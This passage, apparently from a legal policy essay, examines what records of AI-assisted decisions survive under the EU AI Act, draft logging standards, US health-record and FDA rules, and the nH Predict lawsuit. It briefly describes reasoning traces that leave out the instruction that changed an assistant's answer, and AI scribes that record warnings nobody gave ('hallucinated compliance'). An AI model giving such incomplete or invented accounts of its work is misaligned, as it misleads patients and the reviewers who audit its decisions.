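The reviewer can also use the replays to check how much this assistant's traces leave out. Of the 124 runs that recommended discharge with the clause in place, at least about 88 depended on the clause, by the same reasoning as before. Suppose that only 30 of the 124 traces mention it. Then at least about 58 traces omitted an instruction that had changed the answer, and a trace from day 12 that doesn't mention the clause would do little to clear the insurer.

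Traces are still useful as leads, as Ezell and colleagues propose. A trace may contain a factual mistake that the reviewer can check without a replay, such as a statement that the patient climbs stairs unaided when the therapy notes say she gets dizzy. If the company has retired the model, this may be the only use left for the trace. If the model is still available, the trace can suggest what to test next. For example, it might rely on the nurse's remark that the patient's daughter lives with her. The reviewer could delete that remark, run both versions another 200 times and see whether the advice changes.

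## What the EU AI Act requires

A reviewer can rerun a decision only if somebody kept the task specification, and companies often keep no more than the law requires. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets record-keeping duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must document each system, including its objective, and keep that documentation for ten years. Providers and deployers must also keep the logs a system generates as it runs, but the minimum period is only six months. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether those logs must include the instructions people gave the system.

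### When the rules start

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

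Under Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear from Article 111 whether rewriting a system prompt changes the design.

So if the nurse asked about the patient in April 2026, these rules did not require anyone to keep anything. To see what they will require, suppose instead that the insurer and the patient are in an EU country, the software firm puts the assistant on the market in January 2028, the nurse uses it in April, and the family appeals in December.

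### Whether the assistant is high-risk

A system that helps decide whether a 79-year-old keeps her rehabilitation may be high-risk under the Act, depending largely on whose money pays for the care. Two entries in Annex III come close to covering such a system. One covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who gets essential public benefits and services, including healthcare, and when to reduce or withdraw them. The other covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

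A statutory health insurer, or a private company running a public scheme, would probably fall under the first entry. A private insurer handling a claim under its own policy probably would not, because ending payment for a stay is not pricing or, on a natural reading, the risk assessment that goes with pricing. The assistant could also be high-risk as a medical device if EU law required an outside body to check it, but software that helps an insurer decide what to pay for may not have a medical purpose in the legal sense.

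Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the exemption in Article 6 for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only prepare for somebody else's assessment. The software firm might argue that its assistant only prepares for the nurse's decision. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which roughly means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as their health. An assistant that reads a patient's therapy notes and judges whether she can manage at home is almost certainly doing this. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

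From here on, we assume that the insurer runs a statutory scheme and the assistant is high-risk. If the insurer were purely private, the family would probably have to rely on other laws.

### Documentation of the system

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's intended purpose and version, its general logic, the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The provider must also describe relevant changes it makes over the system's life.

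For a scoring system, the line about optimisation is close to what a reviewer needs. It would have required the makers of the hospital risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied to state the score's purpose and the fact that it predicted medical costs in the same document.

The line works less well for a language-model assistant, because much of its goal comes from its prompts. The software firm's system prompt is surely a key design choice, but Annex IV does not require the firm to reproduce the text. "Supports discharge decisions using clinical evidence" would pass as a description whether the assistant was instructed to assess if care was medically needed or to find grounds for discharge by day 14.

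If the insurer added the day-14 instruction itself, the software firm's documentation may not mention it, and deployers don't have to write technical documentation. Under Article 25, however, a deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it gives a general-purpose system, such as an ordinary chatbot, a purpose that makes the system high-risk. The same happens if the deployer makes a "substantial modification" to a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

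Telling an assistant sold as a neutral assessor to argue for one side arguably changes its purpose. If so, the insurer would have had to write its own documentation, including what the system was now designed to optimise for. But a software firm that wanted to protect its customers could list "customer-defined review goals" among the changes it foresaw, which would give the insurer a good argument that it had not modified the system.

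Article 27 requires an insurer running a public scheme to write one document of its own, an assessment of how a high-risk system is likely to affect people's fundamental rights. The insurer must complete it before first using the system and send the results to the authority that enforces the Act. The assessment describes the process in which the insurer will use the system, the people the system may harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. Article 27 does not specifically require the insurer to disclose targets or instructions, though a candid description of its process would mention a target for length of stay.

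The reviewer can also compare what the insurer did with what the provider told it to do. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use, which must cover the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, known risks, the human oversight needed and, when appropriate, the input data. Deployers must follow these instructions and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the instructions require every therapy note from the past week, and the insurer set the system to send only two, the missing note about dizziness is the insurer's mistake.

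Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation available to the authorities for ten years from the date the system went on the market, not from the date of each decision. The provider must therefore keep the documentation for the nurse's assistant until January 2038. That is long enough for an appeal in 2028, but for a decision made in December 2037, the requirement would end only a month later.

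Article 11 requires the provider to keep the documentation current, but Article 18 does not expressly require it to keep superseded versions. If the software firm overwrites the document at each release, a reviewer in December might read an accurate description of a version of the system that the nurse never used. The list of changes required by Annex IV would help the reviewer reconstruct the earlier description, but a dated copy of every version would be much safer.

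The original Act already let small and medium-sized companies document their systems on a simplified form, and the 2026 regulation extends this to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees. The European Commission has to produce the form, and the outside bodies that check some systems must accept it. The form has to cover the same elements as Annex IV, so it should still include a statement of what the system optimises for. But a specialist software firm could easily be small enough to use the form, and reducing the objective to a single vague sentence would be a poor way to save effort.

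For most Annex III systems, including those that decide on benefits, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to read the documentation before the system goes on sale. Nobody outside the firm may notice a vague sentence in that documentation for years.

### Logs of each use

The reviewer needs the logs to find out about day 12. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Under Article 12(2), the system must be able to record events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Article 12(2) does not mention prompts, outputs or what the user did.

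The Act lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Article 12(3) requires these logs to record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that produced a match, and who verified the result. An equivalent list for the insurer's assistant would have included the nurse's question and the nurse's name.

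The general rule has two plausible readings. On the broader reading, the provider must log prompts wherever traceability depends on them. Under Article 12, the logs should make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose, and nobody can trace how a language-model assistant functioned without knowing its instructions. The logs must also help identify substantial modifications. If replacing a neutral question with "Find grounds for discharge by day 14" counted as a substantial modification, a log that didn't reveal the change would fail at one of its stated purposes.

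On the narrower reading, the provider chooses which events to log. The Act defines input data as whatever a system receives or acquires and bases its output on, which would cover the nurse's question and the therapy notes. The legislators included input data in the list for biometric systems but left it out of the general rule. The provider could therefore log only times, errors and version numbers, and argue that these are enough to monitor how the assistant is working.

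The narrower reading fits the wording better, but EU courts often give weight to a law's purpose, which favors the broader reading, so a provider that logs no instructions is taking a risk. The rules don't apply until December 2027, and a court ruling will take longer. Until a court rules, a firm that prefers short logs will have a respectable legal argument for them. Some firms may compromise by logging every change to the system prompt but not what users type. Those logs would include the day-14 instruction but not any opinion the nurse added.

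Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions keep them under their own record rules. Article 26(6) contains no one-year rule for public bodies, although some online summaries say they must keep logs that long.

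In the rehabilitation case, a six-month retention period starting in April 2028 ends in October, two months before the family appeals. The software firm and the insurer could both have deleted the log before the appeal and reasonably believed that they had complied. The family could argue, with good reason, that six months is only a minimum and that a log deleted before patients usually appeal was not kept for an appropriate period, but winning that argument would not recover the log.

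The words "under their control" leave another gap, because the only copy of the nurse's exchange may sit with the company that runs the model, which is normally neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant. But Article 25 requires the software firm to have a written agreement with its model supplier that gives the firm the information and technical access it needs to comply. The firm could use that agreement to secure a copy of each exchange, or at least a signed receipt.

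### The draft logging standards

Technical standards may settle what Article 12 leaves open. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so is then presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act.

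Two logging standards are being developed. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 builds on it and ties it to the Act. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out to national standards bodies for comment. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development in July. The catalogue entry for CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave about six months for the Commission's review before the rules apply.

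The European standard may not change much before then. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), the bodies responsible for it, decided that AI standards can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. In that case, comments from the consultation would not be addressed until the next version. If somebody objected that the draft includes too little about prompts, providers could still be following a version that doesn't address the objection when the rules start to apply.

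The draft of prEN 18229-1 defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An assistant can meet both conditions and still give bad advice about one patient. The definition also leaves out patients and courts, who might need the reconstruction too. It still gives the broader reading some support, because it is hard to verify that an assistant stayed within its purpose without knowing what someone told it to do.

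The draft describes an event as a change, and its examples, which include a change in a temperature reading, a device switching off, and shifts in accuracy or processor use, suggest factory equipment more than office assistants. Editing a system prompt would clearly count as a change, but leaving a bad prompt in place for a year would not, so a log built on this definition might record the edit once and never repeat the text. That is acceptable if the provider keeps the entry for as long as the prompt is in use, but a provider that deletes every entry after six months would lose the wording while the prompt was still in use.

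The draft's retention rule could help the family more than the Act's. It requires the provider to consider whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible and, if so, to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. A wrongly stopped payment can be reversed, but a woman of 79 may not recover from a second broken hip. A provider that took this rule seriously would probably keep the assistant's logs for well over six months.

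CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 that went out for comment, comes closer to answering the nurse's question. It says that logs "can" include user inputs, outputs, decisions and notes, and gives a user overriding the system as an example of an event. It also lists redress for users among the possible aims of logging. But under its firm requirements, the provider decides which events to log. The provider must base that choice on risk, and explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. So if the software firm decided not to log prompts, a reviewer with access to the documentation should be able to read why.

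DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German standards body's contents list for the same draft, has headings for user requests, their outcomes and human oversight among the triggers for a log entry, so the nurse's question would probably create one. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information an entry must contain as details of errors and how the system handled them, plus context such as times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. It does not list the system prompt or the wording of a request. If the final standard follows that list, a firm could comply with an entry that shows when the nurse asked a question and that the assistant answered without an error.

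### Who can ask for the records

Article 21 gives authorities a strong right of access to whatever records still exist. If a competent authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over all the documentation needed to show that the system complies with the Act, and give access to the logs under its control. The authority must keep this information confidential, so the software firm can't refuse simply because its prompts are trade secrets. Article 21 covers only providers. In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 26 sets a looser rule for deployers, requiring them to cooperate with the authorities.

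The family can't use Article 21. It can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, but the authority may not investigate. If it does, it would mainly check whether the assistant meets the Act's requirements. The investigation would also bear on the family's question, whether the discharge was right, if it turned up the day-14 instruction. A family that suspects AI played a part is better off complaining within six months if it can, because the log may be gone if the authority doesn't request it until December.

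The table compares the Act with the decision record that the reviewer would want in December 2028.

| Part of the decision record | Who must keep it under the Act | What may be left after eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The software firm, in its technical documentation | A description, perhaps of a later version |
| Software firm's system prompt | The software firm, at least as a design choice; the full text only on the broader reading of Article 12 | A summary |
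| Insurer's added instruction | Nobody, unless the insurer counts as a provider or the log captures it | Whatever the insurer chose to keep |
| Nurse's question, therapy notes supplied, and answer | Both firms, if their logs contain them | Nothing |
| Model version | The software firm, through its documentation and probably its logs | The version history, without proof of which version answered |
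| Nurse's action | Nobody specifically; logs must identify the person who checked a result only for remote biometric identification | Whatever is in the insurer's own case notes |

The Act therefore protects the parts of a task specification that are the same for every patient much better than the parts specific to this patient. A reviewer investigating a scoring system could still learn a good deal from the documentation, because the objective is fixed and the insurer may have the patient's details in its own files, but a reviewer investigating the assistant would lack the instruction the appeal depends on.

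### What the patient can demand

The Act gives the patient some rights. Article 26 requires the insurer to tell her that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about her. Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation from the insurer of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. She has this right if the insurer bases the decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right to an explanation covers only Annex III systems, so it would not help her if the assistant were high-risk solely as a medical device. It also applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

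Data-protection law may already do so. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit too poor (C-203/22). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The court held that the company had to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

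The insurer might object that this right covers only decisions made solely by automated means, and that a nurse made this one, but that objection may fail. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. If the nurse accepted the recommendation within ten seconds, and nurses at the insurer accept nearly all of them, the family could argue that the assistant had in effect made the decision. If the nurse spent twenty minutes on the therapy notes first, the insurer has the better argument and the family would have to rely on Article 86. The record of what the nurse did therefore helps determine which right applies.

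An insurer without the task specification could still write a letter that looked like an explanation under Article 86. The letter might say that a nurse consulted an AI assistant, that the assistant recommended discharge because the patient could walk forty metres and her wound had healed, and that the nurse agreed. Even if all of this were true, the letter would misdescribe the assistant's role if the instruction had set the discharge date. Such a letter seems unlikely to count as a meaningful explanation, though no court has yet ruled on what Article 86 requires.

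The standard in C-203/22 is even harder to meet without the record, because the court asked for the principles the company had *actually* applied. For a scoring system, the insurer could work these out from the design documents and the patient's details, but the assistant's principles depend on the system prompt in force on day 12, and a later version might contain different principles. To say how different data, such as a note about her dizziness, would have changed the result, the insurer would have to rerun the case with the original model and everything the model had received.

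The insurer could therefore delete its log in October, as the Act's six-month minimum seems to permit, and receive a request in December that it can't answer truthfully. Keeping the task specification doesn't oblige the insurer to send it to the family. The court wanted an explanation in plain terms, and said that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. The insurer could ask for its system prompt to go through that process if it still has the April version.

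## Medical records and the instructions behind clinical advice

A patient's chart is unlikely to contain the instructions behind AI advice, even though patients in the US and the UK have a legal right to see much of what is in it. Clinicians write in the chart mainly to tell the next clinician what is wrong with the patient and what has been done about it. Hospitals also use it to justify their bills and defend the care they gave. People who use the chart for these purposes want the clinician's conclusions, so it can be complete by medical standards without recording what the clinician asked a piece of software.

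### What ends up in the chart

AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft doctors' notes, produce a lot of material that never reaches the chart. About 30% of US doctors use one, according to *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Oman Observer. A single visit can generate audio, a transcript, a summary, a draft note and system logs, according to *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The doctor edits and signs the draft, and usually only the signed version stays in the chart.

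Somebody also has to decide what the scribe should leave out. According to Penn Medicine's *Ambient documentation (AI scribe) frequently asked questions (FAQs)*, the scribe filters out small talk. That is reasonable, but a remark that sounds like small talk can describe a symptom. Suppose a patient mentions that she no longer walks to the shops, and the signed note doesn't include it. The software may have transcribed her words incorrectly, the model may have filtered out the remark as small talk, or the doctor may have cut it. A reviewer who has only the note can't tell whether she made the remark, let alone why it is missing.

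| Material | Where it usually ends up | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Temporary storage, often with the scribe company | What people said, and whether the transcript is right |
| Transcript | Temporary storage | Whether the model left something out of the draft or invented it |
| AI draft | Temporary storage | What the doctor changed before signing |
| Signed note | The chart, for years | What the doctor vouched for |
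| Prompts and settings | Technical files, if anyone keeps them | What the software had instructions to include or omit |
| Alternative recommendations | Technical files, unless the clinician mentions them in the note | Which options the clinician saw and rejected |

Healthcare Dive reports that the scribe produces a different note each time it processes the same visit, so running the audio through it again won't recover a missing draft.

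Two lawyers quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News* want to keep most of this material out of the medical record. Shah would put content that a clinician has reviewed in the record, apply a retention policy to drafts and advice, and keep system logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. Flynn asks whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision. He accepts that prompts may be useful for audits, but warns that keeping too much creates legal risk and makes the clinical account less clear.

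They are right that a doctor treating an emergency shouldn't have to scroll through prompts. Separate files would serve a reviewer just as well if each note referred to them and the hospital kept both equally long. But a hospital could easily separate the files and then delete the technical ones before the notes. Under Flynn's test, the record may also have to include treatments the doctor rejected, which hospitals may not like. If a program displayed three treatments and the doctor chose one, the other two arguably informed the decision.

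### What US patients can ask to see

HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, gives patients a right to information about them in a "designated record set". eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions* defines this set to include a healthcare provider's medical and billing records, and a health plan's systems for enrolment, payment, claims and case or medical management. It also includes any other records these organisations use, even in part, to make decisions about individuals.

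Whether a scribe's transcript belongs to the set depends largely on how people use it. The US health department, HHS, says that organisations need not keep recordings after transcribing them, but that any they keep and use to make decisions about a patient may fall within the set. HHS wrote this in 2002, with tapes in mind. In its example, callers to a health plan's telephone advice line have no right to the tapes if the plan keeps them only to review its customer service.

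By the same reasoning, a hospital has a good argument that a transcript is outside the set if the doctor uses it only to check the draft. But if the doctor puts off writing the note for a week, and a colleague reads the transcript before changing the patient's medication, the transcript has helped someone decide on treatment. *All About AI Scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, warns that busy clinicians who use scribes may be tempted to delay their notes in this way, which could bring the recording or transcript into the set by default.

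UCSF Health, a San Francisco hospital system, tells patients that its recordings are not part of the designated record set and it can't give them copies. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026) advises healthcare organisations to have a clear policy on this. A policy helps if staff follow it, but a transcript that doctors use to make decisions is still part of the set, even if the policy calls it temporary.

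The definition is less helpful to someone looking for instructions, because a "record" has to include protected health information (broadly, information about an identifiable patient). A question about a particular patient, such as the nurse's question in the rehabilitation case, would qualify, and the patient would have a strong claim to it if the insurer kept it in its case-management system. But a system prompt that applies to every patient contains no one's health information. It might become part of the set if the software stored it with the patient's data as a single text, though the insurer could still argue that the patient is entitled only to the parts about her.

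HHS makes a similar distinction for formularies, the lists of drugs that health plans cover. A member has a right to see her own prescriptions and claims, but not the internal memos about how the plan developed its list. An insurer could plausibly argue that its system prompt is more like one of those memos.

### The dispute over a recording in Washington State

In spring 2026 Gail Renee Raphael had a video or telephone appointment with a doctor at The Vancouver Clinic in Washington State. They discussed the doctor's unsuccessful attempts to find a rheumatologist to treat Raphael. At the end, the doctor said she was withdrawing as Raphael's physician. The clinic's AI scribe, DAX, had recorded the conversation, and Raphael asked a court to order the clinic to give her the recording, among other things.

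Washington law generally requires providers to show patients their recorded health information within 15 working days. It exempts information compiled solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes. The clinic argued that the recording was administrative. The American Medical Association (AMA) and two state associations, one for doctors and one for hospitals, supported the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation or handwritten notes and argued that only the final note reflects a doctor's professional judgment and guides the patient's care.

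The court agreed on 7 August. It took "administrative purpose" to mean the internal operation or use of an institution, and found that helping doctors write their notes fitted that meaning. *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry's article on the AMA's own site, describes the decision as one of the first of its kind in the country. The decision is a trial court's reading of one state's law, so courts elsewhere need not follow it.

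The comparison with dictation is weaker when the recording includes the patient. A dictation tape contains only the doctor's account, but DAX recorded both people, and the doctor then wrote the official version of a conversation in which she ended their relationship. If they remember the ending differently, the note gives only her side. The associations' point that the recording contains no professional judgment is a fair reason to leave it out of the chart, but that also makes the recording more useful to anyone trying to settle what the two people said.

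### Deleting recordings after sign-off

A patient in England would have had a better chance of getting the recording, provided she asked quickly. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in June 2026, says the right of access covers audio, transcripts and summaries. Once a patient asks for her data, the organisation should pause any deletion and must be able to supply copies within a month.

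But there may be little time to ask. Under the guidance, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, though it can keep them longer if it needs to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. NHS England's suggested wording for doctors to use with patients includes a promise to delete the recording once the doctor has checked the notes. An organisation that wants to keep recordings for safety monitoring would have to change that wording first.

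US hospitals set their own schedules for deleting recordings. UC Davis Health (2025) said its recordings are deleted within 10 days, although its *Clinical Note-Taking Technology* page says 30. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores files from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90, the Oman Observer article reports. UCSF Health deletes recordings within 30 days and generally doesn't let patients make their own, citing staff privacy. A UCSF patient who later disputes a note will therefore usually have no recording, either the hospital's or their own.

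Goodman and Morgan criticised these practices in "Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?", a December 2025 article in the New England Journal of Medicine. According to IPCSG's *AI Medical Scribes*, a summary on a blog for patients, they argue that hospitals delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice claims. Hospitals keep a transcript long enough for the doctor to edit the note, then destroy it before a lawyer would normally file a suit. Goodman and Morgan believe that most US institutions, and perhaps all, do this. They rely on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, because hospitals generally haven't published their policies. The published retention periods fit the pattern, but there are too few to confirm that most institutions follow it.

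The article gives an invented example of what a note can lose. A patient describes back pain "like fire across the side". The area hurts to touch, ibuprofen doesn't help, and moving doesn't make the pain worse. The scribe records only musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. The patient's words could have pointed to shingles without a rash. A doctor reading the note a month later would see an ordinary backache, and so would a reviewer if the hospital had deleted the transcript.

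Researchers know too little about how often this happens. Healthcare Dive describes a study in which human graders compared primary-care notes from 11 commercial scribes with notes by 18 clinicians. The scribes scored lower in all ten areas of quality, with some of the largest gaps in thoroughness and usefulness. Graders in a test can compare each note with the full conversation, but to count the errors that doctors miss in real clinics, researchers need the transcripts that hospitals are deleting. Goodman and Morgan add that some scribe companies keep transcripts with the identifying details removed and use them to develop products, while the hospitals that treated the patients have none to study.

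Deletion after sign-off also relies heavily on the signer to catch errors. A malpractice insurer quoted by Healthcare Dive expects doctors to check notes less carefully as they come to rely on scribes. Most people will need only the corrected note if the doctor catches an error, but if the doctor misses it and signs, the hospital can delete the evidence that would have exposed it. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes an error called "hallucinated compliance", in which a scribe fills in a standard section about something that nobody discussed or did. For example, a note might look more thorough because it records a warning about side effects that the patient never heard.

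There are good reasons to delete recordings too. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that a recording of a consultation may include details about people who have not agreed to it, such as a daughter's drinking or a neighbour's illness. Doctors used to keep such details out of the record by not writing them down. Stolen recordings could also do far more harm than stolen notes, and patients might say less if they knew a hospital would keep recordings of them for years.

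Fear of malpractice claims is a weaker reason from the patient's point of view, because the same transcript could prove either side right. Experts cited by Healthcare Dive know of no public malpractice case tied to an AI scribe, though such cases take years to emerge.

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which hospitals would keep the audio for a short, fixed period, until the doctor had approved the transcript or quality staff had checked a sample. They would then delete the audio and keep the transcript under a code instead of the patient's name. Reviewers independent of the doctor's managers would compare a sample of transcripts with the medical guidelines in force on the day of the visit, and hospitals would not use the results for discipline.

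They acknowledge that this could change the consultation. A doctor who expects an audit might recite the guideline aloud just so that the transcript includes it. A transcript also can't capture reasoning that nobody voiced, so they want auditors to be able to record "insufficient information" instead of having to pass or fail every decision.

Goodman and Morgan suggest going further in some cases by permanently removing the link between a transcript and the patient. For the most sensitive research, which uses transcripts that still identify people, they suggest new legal protection against the transcripts' use in malpractice suits. These schemes would let hospitals find out how often scribes make mistakes, but most would do little for a particular patient. If the hospital has permanently removed that link, it can't find her transcript when she disputes the note. A coded transcript could still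 help her if the hospital kept the code and the rules allowed her to use the transcript.

### Records about clinical decision software

Software that recommends treatment or predicts risk falls under different US rules. Most of these rules concern the product's purpose, and one of the clearest will soon end.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the electronic record systems that hospitals use. Since January 2025, developers of certified systems that supply predictive tools, such as an alert for sepsis, have had to give users 31 facts about each tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists several, including who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from and how well it performs. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model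 card" to a nutrition label.

The required facts also include a description of the tool's output, such as predicted medical costs, which a doctor or reviewer can compare with the tool's stated aim.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropping the model cards. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out in October and removes only 14 criteria, but it does drop the cards, as well as a requirement that developers manage the risks of these tools. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that the department expects the package to save about $1.5 billion in compliance costs. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts and would be wise to save dated copies of the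 cards they already have.

*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the final rule keeps the privacy and security criteria, which the proposal would also have removed. These criteria matter to reviewers because they include tamper-resistant logs of who viewed or changed a patient's record. Such a log can show that a doctor opened a test result before accepting a recommendation, but it doesn't have to contain the recommendation or the question that prompted it.

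The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for clinicians if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information and support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

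The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It suggests that developers meet the last condition by explaining the software's intended use, the patients it is for, the information it needs and how it reaches its recommendations. It also suggests that the software flag missing patient data, which a clinician could then look for. But the guidance is about what the clinician can see at the time, so a developer can qualify for the exemption, and avoid the FDA's record-keeping rules, even if nobody saves what the software showed.

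Developers of software that does count as a device must keep many more records. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. A manufacturer must write down what the device is for, turn that into specific requirements, test the design against them, and record later changes. It must keep these records for the device's expected lifetime and for at least two years after release. For a language-model product, the records should include the system prompt the manufacturer ships, because changing that prompt changes how the product works. They won't include instructions a hospital adds without telling the manufacturer.

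The FDA's rules on electronic records, known as Part 11, come closest to the audit trail a reviewer would want. A computer must automatically record the date and time when someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not obscure the earlier version. The organisation must keep the trail for as long as the record. But Part 11 applies to records that other FDA rules require, such as a manufacturer's design file or the data from a drug trial, and these don't normally include a doctor's question to a chatbot.

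| Record | Does it show the system's purpose? | Does it show the individual request? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed note | Rarely | Only if the clinician writes it down |
| Scribe transcript | No | It shows the conversation, but not the scribe's instructions |
| ONC model card | Yes, until the requirement ends | No |
| Log of access to a patient's record | No | It shows who opened or changed what, but not necessarily any question to an AI tool |
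| FDA design file | Yes | No |
| FDA audit trail | Only if it covers changes to the design file | No |

Neither set of rules is likely to cover an insurer's software for reviewing claims. ONC certifies record systems used by hospitals and doctors. The 2016 law also excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, including software that determines eligibility for health benefits, although that clause is about software for healthcare facilities.

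### Staff targets in the nH Predict case

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth Group's nH Predict concerns a task that may never have been written into any software. The company denies using this length-of-stay tool in place of physicians' judgment to refuse care to members of its Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled Americans). In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The plaintiffs point to plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The case therefore depends more on who made the decisions than on how accurate the tool was.

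The alleged target that Potter reported, of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projections, would have limited how far staff could depart from those projections. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the company applied the target to each patient, staff had almost no room to disagree with the projection. If it applied the target to the average across a caseload, staff could let one patient stay longer, but only by sending others home earlier.

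Even if the tool's projections were correct on average, some patients with a projected stay of 20 days would be ready to leave after 14 and others would need 30. The projection would help staff plan home care in time, but the target would give them a reason to treat 20 days as a limit for the patients who needed 30. The pressure on staff would have been much the same if the company had replaced the algorithm with a printed table of average stays.

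The target could matter even if the company is right that only physicians deny care and that they don't rely on the tool. If care coordinators decide which cases reach a physician and when, a target could lead them to refer patients as soon as the projected days run out. The projection could then determine whose care came up for review, even if physicians judged each case independently.

The March 2026 discovery order excluded the tool's source code but included records of how the company pays, reviews and disciplines the staff who make care recommendations. If the alleged target existed, those records are more likely than the code to reveal it.

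A patient could not count on getting those records by asking for her file. HHS lists performance evaluations and business planning records as examples of material that may fall outside the designated record set, because organisations don't use them to make decisions about individual patients. That reasoning would be harder to apply to a target for when staff should end care, but a patient would first have to know that the target existed. An insurer could easily keep a length-of-stay target on file, because it contains no patient's private information, fits in one sentence and may change only once a year.

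## Financial records and the instructions behind advice and credit

A US brokerage firm would find it harder than a health insurer to keep a staff target out of its records, because of record-keeping duties that have nothing to do with AI. If a manager emails a sales target to the team, the firm has to keep the email for at least three years. If the target affects what staff earn, the firm must also keep a description of how it works out their pay.

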